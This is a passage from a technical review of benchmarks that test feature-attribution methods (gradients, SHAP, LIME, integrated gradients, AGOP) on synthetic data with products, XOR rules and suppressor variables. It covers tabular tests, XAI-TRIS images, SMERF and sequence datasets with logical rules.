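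RING is easy for random forests and mRMR because each relevant column is informative alone. Decision trees split on one column at a time, and splitting the ring along either relevant column makes the resulting groups purer. Splitting XOR data on one column leaves half the rows positive on both sides, so the tree gains nothing from using a relevant column first. mRMR also scores each column by the information it shares with the label, so it misses a pure product for the same reason that a network trained on a single weather field does.

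The random forest and TreeSHAP results do suggest a difference between explanations. Both measures describe random forests, but on XOR the forest's own importances filled 72 of the 132 places and TreeSHAP filled only 53, a much larger gap than any among the ten methods applied to the networks.

Two harder tasks combine the rules. In RING+XOR, a row is positive if it satisfies either rule, and each rule uses its own pair of columns. RING+XOR+SUM adds a third way to be positive, a high sum of two more columns plus some noise. The ten attribution methods scored 33 to 36 percent on RING+XOR, where chance is about 20 percent, and 55 to 56 percent on RING+XOR+SUM, where chance is about 25 percent. On RING+XOR+SUM, the networks tended to find the XOR columns, forests and mRMR found the ring columns, and most methods found the summed columns.

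Passemiers and colleagues conclude that neural network interpretation is "still far from being reliable" when a few entangled columns are hidden among many irrelevant ones. This is a fair warning to a biologist with 1,000 patients and 2,000 genes, who needs both the network and its explanation to work. But the benchmark provides little evidence about the attribution methods alone above 64 columns. They themselves warn that the selected columns depend heavily on how well the model fits the data.

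### Telling a bad network from a bad explanation

One remedy is to score explanations only for models that predict well. On the XOR task, this would remove most of the larger tables, and the ten methods would score nearly perfectly on the rest. But a model can predict well and still use irrelevant inputs, as the climate example with three fields showed.

A better remedy is to skip training and test the explanation method on the true function. Oh runs every synthetic experiment twice, once on the true function and once on a model fitted to data from that function. Errors in the first run come from the explanation method, while errors in the second also include the model's. One of the eight test functions is the XOR of two columns plus half of a third.

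Some methods work only on neural networks and can't explain a formula, so researchers can test them on networks whose weights are set by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs such networks with trained ones, which allows the same comparison. *WOMBAT* (2026) uses models with known rules to test explanations of predictions about molecules. It checked the models on millions of molecules without finding an error, so when an explanation is wrong, the model can't be the reason. But failures on these models don't show how common such failures are in ordinary trained networks, and *WOMBAT* advises against using its results to rank methods.

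A third option is to keep the explanation method and train the model on more data. If the score rises, the model was at least part of the problem. Later repeats of two older tests allow this comparison for a product of inputs.

### Earlier tests on x₁ × x₂

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X, which trains a second network to pick the inputs most informative about a model's output on each row. Their first test has ten normally distributed inputs and a yes-or-no label whose probability depends on x₁x₂. They ranked the inputs for 10,000 rows and recorded the median rank of the two relevant ones, which is 1.5 at best. They show the results only as box plots. L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) ranked the relevant inputs highest. The gradient and gradient times input did less well.

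By contrast, all the methods came close to the best possible ranks when the label depended on a sum of four squares. This suggests that the product made the task harder for the gradient methods, but the two labels also differ in how noisy they are. The sum of squares varies nearly three times as much as the product, so its label depends less on chance. With the product, even someone who knew the exact rule could predict only about 63 percent of the labels correctly.

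That noise also makes the error rate a weaker check on the network. Chen and colleagues thought it safe to assume from the error rate that the network had learned the relevant inputs and ignored the others. But when the best possible model is wrong on 37 percent of rows, a network can respond to several irrelevant inputs and still have an error rate close to the best.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) proposes a similar method that also decides how many columns to select for each row, and tests it on the same kind of label with 11 columns and then with 100. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) reprints these results, and *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) repeats the tests. The table shows the percentage of the two relevant columns that each method found.

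| Method | 2019, 11 columns, 10,000 rows | 2026, 11 columns, 10,000 rows | 2026, 11 columns, 1,000,000 rows | 2019, 100 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L2X | 100 | 30 | 100 | 6.1 |
| SHAP | 60.4 | 64 | 98 | 4.4 |
| LIME | 13.8 | 19 | 24 | 0 |
| Guessing two columns | 18 | 18 | 18 | 2 |

SHAP's rise from 64 to 98 percent shows that the model, an ensemble of decision trees, was the main problem. The explanation method stayed the same, but the trees learned the product much better from a hundred times as many rows.

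More data hardly helped LIME. This method randomly changes the inputs around the row it explains and fits a sum of separate effects to the model's outputs. If the changes make x₂ positive about as often as negative, x₁ has no separate effect on average, so the fit misses the product even when the model has learned it. At both data sizes, LIME found every relevant column in the sum of four squares, where each column has its own effect. Its failure on the product therefore seems to come from the explanation method rather than the model, although Ellinson and colleagues ran the larger test only once.

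L2X is harder to judge because it must itself be trained on the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the original version used a million training rows, and that L2X often performed poorly with 1,000. This fits L2X's rise from 30 to 100 percent, but not the 100 percent that Yoon and colleagues obtained with 10,000 rows. Evidently, two teams can get very different results from the same method even when they use the same rule and the same number of rows.

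INVASE found both columns in every test in the table, and *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) reproduced the result for 11 columns. With 100 columns, however, its success depended on a setting that penalises selecting more columns. When Ellinson and colleagues chose this setting by the usual tuning procedure, INVASE scored 0 on a measure that combines missed columns with wrong selections. It scored 100 when they chose the setting by knowing which columns mattered, but someone with real data would not have that information.

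In three further tasks, one rule determines the label when an eleventh column is negative, and another rule does otherwise. This switch column is relevant in every row because the effect of the other columns depends on it. INVASE identified the switch in only about 51 percent of rows and L2X in about 58 percent, while Hide&Seek and an older method, REAL-x, were close to perfect.

Ellinson and colleagues explain how a method can miss a relevant column like this. INVASE trains one network to select columns and another to predict from them, with zeros in place of the unselected columns. The two networks can learn to use a zero in the switch column to mean, say, that the first rule applies. Predictions stay accurate, but INVASE then marks the switch as unimportant in the half of cases where the first rule applies. Occluding a trained model avoids this problem because the model can't learn to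 use the baseline value as a signal.

Attribution methods can also disagree about XOR when the table is small. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025), the highest-scoring inputs for XOR were exactly the relevant ones in 83 percent of cases for DeepLIFT, 69 percent for Shapley values, 68 percent for the gradient and 20 percent for gradient times input. If the inputs were 0 and 1, the last figure is low because gradient times input gives zero to any input that is 0, and both relevant inputs are 1 in only a quarter of the rows.

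### A truth computed as gradient times input

A recent benchmark uses much smaller tables but scores each row separately. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 5,000 rows and 20 columns. Each row belongs to one of three classes, and each class has a formula that gives it a score. The label is the class with the highest score after adding some noise. There are three versions:

- **Linear.** Each score is a weighted sum of the same five columns.
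- **Sparse nonlinear.** The scores use five columns and include squares, a sine, a cosine and the product x₂x₃.
- **Interaction.** The scores are x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄, so six columns are relevant.

The networks classified 92.1, 85.1 and 84.0 percent of the test rows correctly. Katakam scored explanations only for the correctly classified rows, since a network that gives a wrong answer may have used other columns. The table shows the interaction results, averaged over four repeats. Rank correlation compares the order of all 20 columns with the true order, and noise share is the fraction of total absolute attribution that goes to irrelevant columns.

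| Method | Rank correlation | Top-6 score | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

Katakam calculated the true attributions for the two nonlinear versions as gradient times input on the real formulas. This favours methods that calculate attributions in a similar way. Suppose the winning score is x₀x₁ + x₂, with x₀ = x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.7. Gradient times input gives 1, 1 and 0.7, so x₂ ranks last. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct by their own method's definition, but only the gradient times input ranking counts as correct in the benchmark.

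The same convention affects the noise share. If the network's responses to irrelevant columns add 0.5 to the total, the noise share is 0.5/3.2, or 16 percent, for gradient times input and 0.5/2.2, or 23 percent, for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients looks noisier only because it divides the product between its factors.

In practice, this advantage made little difference for plain gradient times input, which did about as well as integrated gradients and worse than SHAP. The networks' own errors probably had more influence. Even on the linear task, where the two methods would agree exactly on the true formula, gradient times input put 30 percent of its total attribution on irrelevant columns.

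Katakam attributes the 84 percent accuracy on the interaction task to label noise, and calls the remaining gap irreducible because the network reached 100 percent on its training rows. But the training labels are noisy too, so a network that gets all of them right has memorised some of the noise, and the irrelevant columns can help it do so. If each class score has its own independent noise, a rough calculation suggests that the true formulas would classify about 90 percent of rows correctly. The networks therefore seem to have learned the rule only partly, and keeping only the rows they classified correctly doesn't remove their dependence on irrelevant columns.

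The scores are also hard to interpret because the true top six may include ties. The ground truth for the linear version uses only the winning class's formula. If this also holds for the interaction version, the score x₀x₁ + x₂ has only three relevant columns, and the other three places in the true top six go to columns tied at zero. A method that put the right three columns first and ordered the rest at random would then get a top-6 score of about 0.59, so 0.521 is better than it looks.

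The choice of class also matters because a classifier compares scores. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so training doesn't determine each class's score separately. A network could classify every row correctly and still use x₃, x₄ and x₅ in its score for the first class. If an explanation reported that use, the benchmark would count it as an error in the explanation.

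AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, changes the gradient before multiplying it by the input. It averages the product of each pair of gradient entries over the training rows, which gives a matrix with large entries for columns the network often responds to strongly. It then drops the matrix's weakest directions and multiplies each row's gradient by what remains. This suppresses columns that have little effect across the training set.

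In the three-field climate example, the network had learned a × b × c but also gave each irrelevant position a weight of 0.01. Over random maps, the average squared gradient is 1 for each factor and 0.0001 for each irrelevant position, so the filter with Katakam's cutoff would remove all the irrelevant positions. It would rank the three factors first even on the map where they were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, although an irrelevant position with the value 2 contributed twice as much to the network's output as their product did.

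That answer describes the data correctly but misdescribes the network. Sarpong and Commey recommend that a paper claiming a method is generally superior should identify the failure the method addresses and its trade-offs. AGOP-IxG addresses noise in the network's gradients, and its trade-off is that the filter can hide columns the network used.

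## Images with planted shapes: XAI-TRIS and the dispute over what counts as relevant

A filter that hides inputs with no information about the answer could also be seen as working correctly, even if the network used those inputs. Researchers disagree about this, and much of the disagreement concerns the test images that Clark, Wilming and Haufe published as *XAI-TRIS* (2024). Each image contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. A network has to sort the images into two classes, and only the shapes depend on the class.

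Let a be an image that is 1 on a shape and 0 elsewhere. The T-shape, a_T, is near the top left, and the L-shape, a_L, is near the bottom right. The background is η, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the shape. Apart from some smoothing and rescaling, these formulas give each pixel x:

| Rule | Formula | What differs between the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | αa + (1 − α)η | a is a_T or a_L |
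| Multiplicative | (1 − αa) × η | a is a_T or a_L |
| Shifted and rotated | αR(a) + (1 − α)η | a is a_T or a_L, and R moves and turns it at random |
| XOR | α(±a_T ± a_L) + (1 − α)η | the two signs match or differ |

The multiplicative rule multiplies a shape by the background, not one shape by another. The noise stays the same outside the shape, but on the shape it shrinks to 1 − α of its usual strength, or a fifth when α = 0.8.

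A network doesn't need to multiply pixels to find that patch. If the noise is independent and normally distributed around zero, the best possible classifier only has to compare how strongly the pixels vary in the two positions:

(sum of xᵢ² over the L position) − (sum of xᵢ² over the T position)

A positive result means the pixels at the T position vary less, so the image probably contains a T. The result is a sum of squared pixel values, so it is additively separable. Products of different pixels enter the best classifier only when the background pixels are correlated.

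Despite the names, the XOR images are a better test of inputs that multiply each other. Let t be the sum of the pixels in the T position and l the sum in the L position. With independent noise, the best classifier chooses the class by the sign of t × l, so every pixel of one shape interacts with every pixel of the other.

### Random scores and edge filters

Most of the images are 64 by 64 pixels, and a smaller version has 8 by 8. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and required an accuracy of at least 80 percent. A linear model can't reach this on the multiplicative or XOR images with noise backgrounds, because the pixel values in both classes are symmetric around zero and a linear cut-off can classify at most 75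 percent correctly.

XAI-TRIS tested 16 attribution methods, including the gradient and integrated gradients but not plain occlusion. The methods closest to occlusion were permutation importance, which shuffles a pixel's values between images, and Shapley values estimated by sampling. For comparison, XAI-TRIS also scored random maps, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace filters, which mark edges without using a model.

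The three measures were the top-k score (called precision in the paper), the share of the total attribution that falls on the shapes, and the earth mover's distance, which is how far the attribution would have to move to cover the shapes evenly. For the linear and multiplicative rules, both the T and L positions count as relevant, because an absent L is as informative as a present T. With fixed shapes, guessing gives a top-k score of about 12.5 percent.

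The study shows its scores as box plots without a table. It concludes that popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps and edge filters, and that explanations varied greatly between types of network.

The edge filters succeed partly because of the images. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, point out that such filters easily find sharp-edged shapes. On brain scans with soft artificial lesions, integrated gradients put 10.6 percent of their attribution on the lesions and the gradient put 6.7 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for the Sobel filter and 4.4 percent for the Laplace filter. Both attribution methods did better than the filters here, but they still put most of their attribution outside the lesions.

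### Average gradients on the same images

In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) reports results for the 8 by 8 images with independent noise, of which a small convolutional network classified 80 to 94 percent correctly, depending on the rule. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product, the matrix behind the AGOP-IxG filter for tables. AGOP-Global uses only its diagonal, the average squared gradient of each pixel over the training images, so its map is the same for every image. AGOP-Weighted multiplies each image's gradient by the square root of that map, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. The table shows the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel was on a shape, compared with about 6 percent for guessing.

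| Method | Linear | Multiplicative | Shifted and rotated | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 9.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Gradient | 66.7 | 30.4 | 77.4 | 20.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.9 | 44.6 | 76.4 | 32.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 69.7 | 10.0 | 97.3 | 20.2 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 64.2 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 34.9 |
| AGOP-Global | 49.1 | 50.6 | 9.8 | 49.7 |

Integrated gradients did best when the shapes moved but, leaving aside the random map, did worst on the multiplicative images. On those images, their highest-scoring area had an overlap of 0.048 with the shape, compared with 0.060 for a random map and 0.337 for AGOP-Global. Katakam writes that integrated gradients can fail on multiplicative interactions because individual pixels may have small gradients even on the shape.

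A narrower definition of relevance may be part of the explanation. AGOP-Global ranks the same pixel highest in every image for a given rule, and for the three rules with fixed shapes, that pixel counted as correct in about half of the images. It must therefore lie in one of the two shape positions and count only when the right shape is there. Under the original definition, which includes both positions, AGOP-Global would have scored 100 percent.

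Integrated gradients scores especially poorly under the narrower definition because a shape in a multiplicative image shrinks the values of the pixels it covers. On the ideal sum of squares, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each relevant pixel a score of xᵢ², ignoring the sign. The shape's pixels therefore score low, and the noisier pixels where the other shape would have been score high. With α = 0.8, only about 6 percent of the attribution would fall on the shape that is present, which is no better than guessing, even though every nonzero score is on a pixel that the classifier needs. Katakam reports 6.2 percent. A trained network need not follow the ideal rule, so this may not fully explain the result, but a score near chance doesn't show that multiplication made the method fail.

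Katakam also concludes that all the methods fail on XOR, because their overlaps with the shapes were close to zero or negative. An overlap can't be negative, so something probably went wrong in the measurement. Shapes with a minus sign may have been counted as negative areas that cancelled the others, which would explain why even the random map put only 0.1 percent of its attribution on the shapes instead of about 12.5 percent. The methods seem to do better when judged by the pixel with the highest attribution. For the gradient and integrated gradients, that pixel was on a shape about four times as often as for the random map, and for AGOP-Global it was evidently on a shape too. This agrees with the climate example, where averaging the size of the gradient also worked for a product as long as the relevant positions stayed fixed.

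### An input that only removes noise

The original XAI-TRIS measures count attribution outside the shapes as wrong even when the network uses those pixels. A network can have a good reason to use them if the background is correlated, as a smaller example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows. The class z is either 1 or −1, and there are two inputs:

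x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The first input, x₁, is the class plus noise, and the second, x₂, is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ subtracts the noise and is always right. An input like x₂, which doesn't predict the class by itself but helps the model remove noise from another input, is called a suppressor. In the correlated images, background pixels near a shape are suppressors because they share noise with the pixels on the shape.

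Suppose z = −1 and η = 1.5, so the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.5. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give 0.5 to x₁ and −1.5 to x₂, so the suppressor x₂ ranks first by magnitude. If the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, this happens in 31 percent of cases, and the share approaches 50 percent as the variance grows.

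Filling in absent inputs with their expected values doesn't solve the problem. In this case, it gives Shapley values of about −0.27 for x₁ and −0.73 for x₂. By itself, x₁ = 0.5 indicates the wrong class, and x₂ corrects this.

Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, any score for x₂ is a false positive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), from the same research group, gives practical reasons for the standard. An expert checking a model against medical knowledge may reject a good model because its explanation highlights a suppressor. An explanation may also lead someone to change a suppressor to try to change the outcome, although this can have no effect in the real world. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from one brain region and uses a sensor over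 a healthy region to remove noise. A doctor who sees both regions highlighted could conclude that both are diseased.

The opposing view, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also adopted as their standard, is that an attribution should show what the model uses. In the two-input model with noise of variance 1, the error rate rises from 0 to 16 percent if the sensor for x₂ breaks and always reads zero. The engineer responsible for the model therefore needs to know that it depends on x₂, even though a doctor looking for signs of disease doesn't.

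The choice of standard for relevance can reverse a method's score even when the model and the attributions stay the same. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 1.5, and a method ranks x₂ first. Its top-1 score is 0 if only x₁ is relevant, and its top-2 score is 1 if both inputs are relevant.

The XAI-TRIS group acknowledges part of this difficulty in *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a proposed platform for such benchmarks. They write that a model should ideally learn only the planted patterns, but that in practice models also use suppressors. An explanation that accurately shows this use then scores lower. Low scores on correlated backgrounds are therefore good evidence that these maps don't reliably show where the class information is, but much weaker evidence that they misdescribe the networks.

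### A suppressor inside a product

Gjølbye and colleagues also put a suppressor into a product. Two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, determine the class by the sign of s₁ × s₂, and d is noise:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The model (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) removes the noise and recovers s₁ × s₂. Its gradients for the three inputs are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradients are −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor, x₃, has the largest. The suppressor ranks first whenever the signals have opposite signs, which is half the time.

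If only x₁ and x₂ count as relevant, and the signals are independent with equal variance, the gradient's average top-2 score is about 0.60, below the 0.67 expected from random guessing. If every input the model uses counts as relevant, all three do, and the gradient gets a perfect score.

PatternLocal, the proposed remedy, starts from a linear approximation of the model around one case, such as the gradient. It then replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the approximation's output across nearby training examples. In the additive example, the output is z, which covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so x₂, the suppressor, scores zero. In the product example, x₃ also scores zero, and the scores of x₁ and x₂ stay in the same proportion as their gradients.

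That derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood around the case, the inputs vary almost independently, and x₃ would keep a score close to its gradient. The neighbourhood must therefore be fairly wide, but a wide one may not fit the model's behaviour at that point. The team chose the width by comparing explanations with the known truth on separate images, which no one can do with real data. With these settings, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR images. On moving shapes with correlated backgrounds, the edge filters did as well or better.

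Another remedy is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five such transformations on the 8 by 8 images. Correlated backgrounds lowered the average top-k score, and three of the transformations brought it almost back to its level with independent noise. The benefit varied between attribution methods. In the additive example, subtracting from x₁ the part that x₂ predicts leaves z, so a new model can ignore x₂. But computing the transformed input still requires x₂, and the new model's attribution does not cover that step.

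Products also create a problem for the statistical standard. In XOR, neither input has any association with the class on its own, so the condition that Wilming and colleagues propose would make both unimportant if applied to one input at a time. XAI-TRIS nevertheless counts the XOR shapes as relevant, because its ground truth comes from how the images were made. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a suppressor as independent of the target until another input is known, and the inputs of XOR also fit that description.

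If the noise multiplies the signal, the distinction between signal and suppressor can disappear. Let η be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₁ = z × η and x₂ = η, where z is the class. The model recovers the class as x₁ × x₂, using the pure noise in x₂ to unscramble x₁. But each input on its own looks like a fair coin toss, and swapping the two leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no analysis of the data could show which input is the suppressor. Deciding whether a high score for x₂ is a false positive therefore requires knowing how the data were produced.

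### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some maps fail by both standards. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the training data, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The network trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. The probability that it scored a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

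The team then measured how much importance five methods, including integrated gradients, gave to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3 percent. The maps looked much like the output of an edge filter.

Some attribution to the watermark is correct even for the network that never saw one in training. Its performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark affected its output. But the first network depended on the watermark much more, and a method that described the networks well should have shown a much larger difference between them. The study didn't include the plain gradient or occlusion, so the result may not apply to them.

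In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this kind of failure that doesn't require knowing which positions are relevant. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and recalculates the maps. A related check compares the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't reveal much about what the network learned. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) report in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that only a few methods passed, including the gradient.

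*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) restates the idea as a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis had not corrected for its many comparisons. The paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomized copies of it, which serve as the null hypothesis. A finding has to be stronger in the trained network than in the copies. The paper calls correcting false positives of this kind "a low bar", because incompatible explanations can still fit the same network equally well.

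Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the trained weights. Suppose a method calculates the exact gradient and then moves every score ten pixels to the right. Its maps change completely when the weights are randomized, so it passes, but its highest scores are in the wrong places. The test can't settle the dispute about suppressors either, because the scores for x₁ and x₂ both change with the weights, whichever of them we count as relevant.

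Failing the test is more informative but not conclusive. An untrained convolutional network can also respond to edges, so accurate maps of the trained and randomized networks may look similar.

### Networks with a verified rule

Kim and colleagues found that methods can pass the randomization test and still highlight the wrong objects. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses the network's own rule as the ground truth for relevance. The images are black, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The researchers train a network to follow a chosen rule, then compare its predictions on images that differ in only one object. This confirms that the object affects the prediction without relying on an explanation.

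For the two rules that use a single object, such as "the large box is present", most methods put more than half of their attribution on the right object on average, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did not. The black background probably partly explains this, because black pixels can have a large gradient but score zero under methods that multiply by the input. When the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case results of all methods were far below one half, even for the simple rules.

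Five rules combine several objects. One is a logical AND that is true only if both boxes are present, regardless of the letter. The other four are conditional rules, in which one object determines which other object matters. On these five rules, the average share of attribution on the relevant objects fell for every method, mostly to below one half. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT stayed around one half. Only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, on the AND rule, put more than half of its attribution on the relevant objects in every tested combination of relevant and irrelevant objects.

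These failures are harder to blame on the networks than those in XAI-TRIS, because the networks followed their rules almost perfectly. But the conditional rules still require a decision about what counts as relevant. Under one of them, the large box determines the class if the small box is present, and otherwise the letter does. If an image has the letter A and the small box but no large box, the network chooses class 0, and SMERF counts the small box as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. Removing the small box doesn't change the class, because the letter A also leads to class 0, and removing the letter instead doesn't change it either. As with OR, a test based on single removals would find neither relevant.

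## Logical AND, OR and XOR in sequences, and tests that delete inputs

When a rule has only a few true-or-false inputs, a tester can list every combination and work out which inputs settle each answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, did this for 21 datasets of short sequences. In one of them, eight inputs follow a rule of this form:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND (x₅ XOR x₆)

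The last two inputs, x₇ and x₈, never affect the label. The dataset contains all 256 input combinations, with −1 for false and 1 for true. Other datasets join the three groups by OR or XOR, put three inputs in each group, or allow four values per input, which gives up to 65,536 combinations. The simplest datasets have a single group of four inputs or two groups of the same kind.

In this study, XOR is true when exactly one input is true. With two inputs, this rule is the sign of a product. With four, each input is informative by itself, so the rule is not a pure product. If x₁ is false, 3 of the 8 combinations of the other inputs make the rule true, but if x₁ is true, only 1 does. Joining two XOR pairs with another XOR gives a pure product, −x₁x₂x₃x₄. The study's XOR category covers all datasets that use only XOR, including both kinds of four-input rule, so its XOR results are only partly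 about products.

Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, which use attention weights to combine information from different positions. About 75 percent of these networks classified every held-out row correctly, and the main analyses use only those. A network that hasn't learned the rule may depend on the wrong inputs, as probably happened in the tables with hundreds of columns. If a network classifies all 256 combinations correctly, changing x₇ or x₈ never changes its answer. The test used to select networks is slightly weaker because it checks only the held-out rows, a fifth or a tenth of the total.

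### Needed inputs and irrelevant inputs

For each row, Schwenke and Atzmueller worked out the smallest sets of inputs that determine the label. If x₁ is false in the example above, the label is false whatever the other inputs are, so x₁ alone is enough. If the label is true, the smallest set has five inputs: x₁, x₂, x₅, x₆ and a true input from the OR pair.

A good saliency map should score the needed inputs above every irrelevant one. Where inputs are redundant, as with two true inputs to OR, the map has to highlight at least one of them. The study calls the irrelevant inputs a baseline. They show how high a method scores inputs that don't matter, which is useful because a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean "irrelevant" for every method. This baseline is different from a reference value that represents an absent input.

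The table shows results for seven of the 14 methods. The first two columns are percentages averaged over all datasets, with both classes weighted equally. The other columns are average ranks, from 1 (best) to 14.

| Method | Rows with a needed input too low | Informative inputs too low | AND rank | OR rank | XOR rank | Rank with all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4 | 21.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
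| DeepLIFT | 32.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| LRP-Rollout | 34.8 | 29.3 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Feature permutation | 35.1 | 27.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2 | 35.8 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Attention | 48.1 | 42.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| SHAP-IQ | 51.9 | 35.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

Feature permutation replaces an input's value with its value from another row, so it is the closest method here to occlusion. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, and SHAP-IQ estimates similar scores for groups of inputs. Attention uses the transformer's attention weights as scores, and LRP-Rollout combines those weights across layers.

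All 14 methods did better than guessing. Their failure rates ranged from 21.5 to 43.9 percent, while random scoring would rank an informative input below the higher-scoring of two irrelevant inputs two times in three.

Integrated gradients did best on AND, LRP-Rollout on OR and feature permutation on XOR. Feature permutation probably did well on XOR because changing either input of a two-input XOR always changes the answer. But a shuffle leaves a binary input unchanged about half the time. Unless the method averages over many shuffles, an unchanged input scores zero even if it is relevant. This may be why feature permutation did worse on the location measures than expected from its XOR rank.

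The ranks are weaker evidence about location than the percentages, because only one of the four groups of measures they combine tests whether relevant inputs score above irrelevant ones. The averages for Attention and LRP-Rollout also cover different networks from the other methods' averages, because those two methods work only on transformers. The study's charts of the location measures show that every method did poorly on datasets containing XOR.

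### Does a wrong location mean a wrong score?

Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that no method consistently captured all the relevant information. That conclusion rests only on the location measures, but their overall ranking also depends on other expectations, such as that a score of 5 means as much in one row as in another. To test this, they averaged the scores for each input value in each class and used the averages to predict the network's answers. Integrated gradients had an average rank of 1.25 for location but only 10.5 on this test, while GradCAM averaged 11.0 for location and 2.5 on this test.

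A perfect map can fail that test. For two-input XOR with values of −1 and 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each relevant input a score of 1/2 in absolute size in every row, so both always rank above the irrelevant inputs. But the averages are the same for true and false values and for both classes, so they can't predict the value or the class.

An attribution method can fail to locate the relevant inputs even when its scores describe the network correctly. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true and the rule is x₁ OR x₂, so x₃ is irrelevant. A network gives the answer "true" a probability of 0.99, which drops to 0.98 if x₃ is set to false. Setting x₁ or x₂ alone to false does not change this probability. Occlusion therefore gives 0 to both relevant inputs and 0.01 to x₃. The study would count this row as a failure, even though the network always answers correctly and the scores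 exactly match the changes in its probability.

Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that small responses of this kind explain why Shapley methods did worse than expected. They suggest using networks with zero error but note that these are very hard to train. A simpler check would be to explain the predicted class, coded as 0 or 1, instead of the probability. If the network classifies every combination correctly and each removed input is replaced with true or false, occlusion and the Shapley value would give the irrelevant inputs exactly zero. Any remaining failures would come from the methods.

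The choice of replacement value may also matter. The software the study used for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP replaces absent inputs with zero by default, a value between false and true that never occurs in the two-valued datasets.

### Scores for pairs

Four of the methods can produce second-order scores for pairs of inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller repeated the prediction test with an average for each pair of values instead of each single value. The share of the network's answers predicted correctly rose from 60.0 to 76.5 percent for attention and from 52.9 to 60.5 percent for SHAP-IQ.

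They present this as a practical advantage of second-order scores, but methods without pair scores also improved. For these methods, the study copied each input's score into a grid. KernelSHAP rose from 51.1 to 67.0 percent and integrated gradients from 50.1 to 63.4 percent. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from recording which values occur together rather than from scoring pairs. For the pure product of four inputs, pairs are not enough, because knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the label without the other two.

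### Deleting inputs in order

Most attribution studies have no ground truth for which inputs are relevant, so they test the ranking on the model itself. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests for images. The deletion test removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A fast drop is good and gives a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from an image without the pixels and adds them in the same order, so a fast rise is good.

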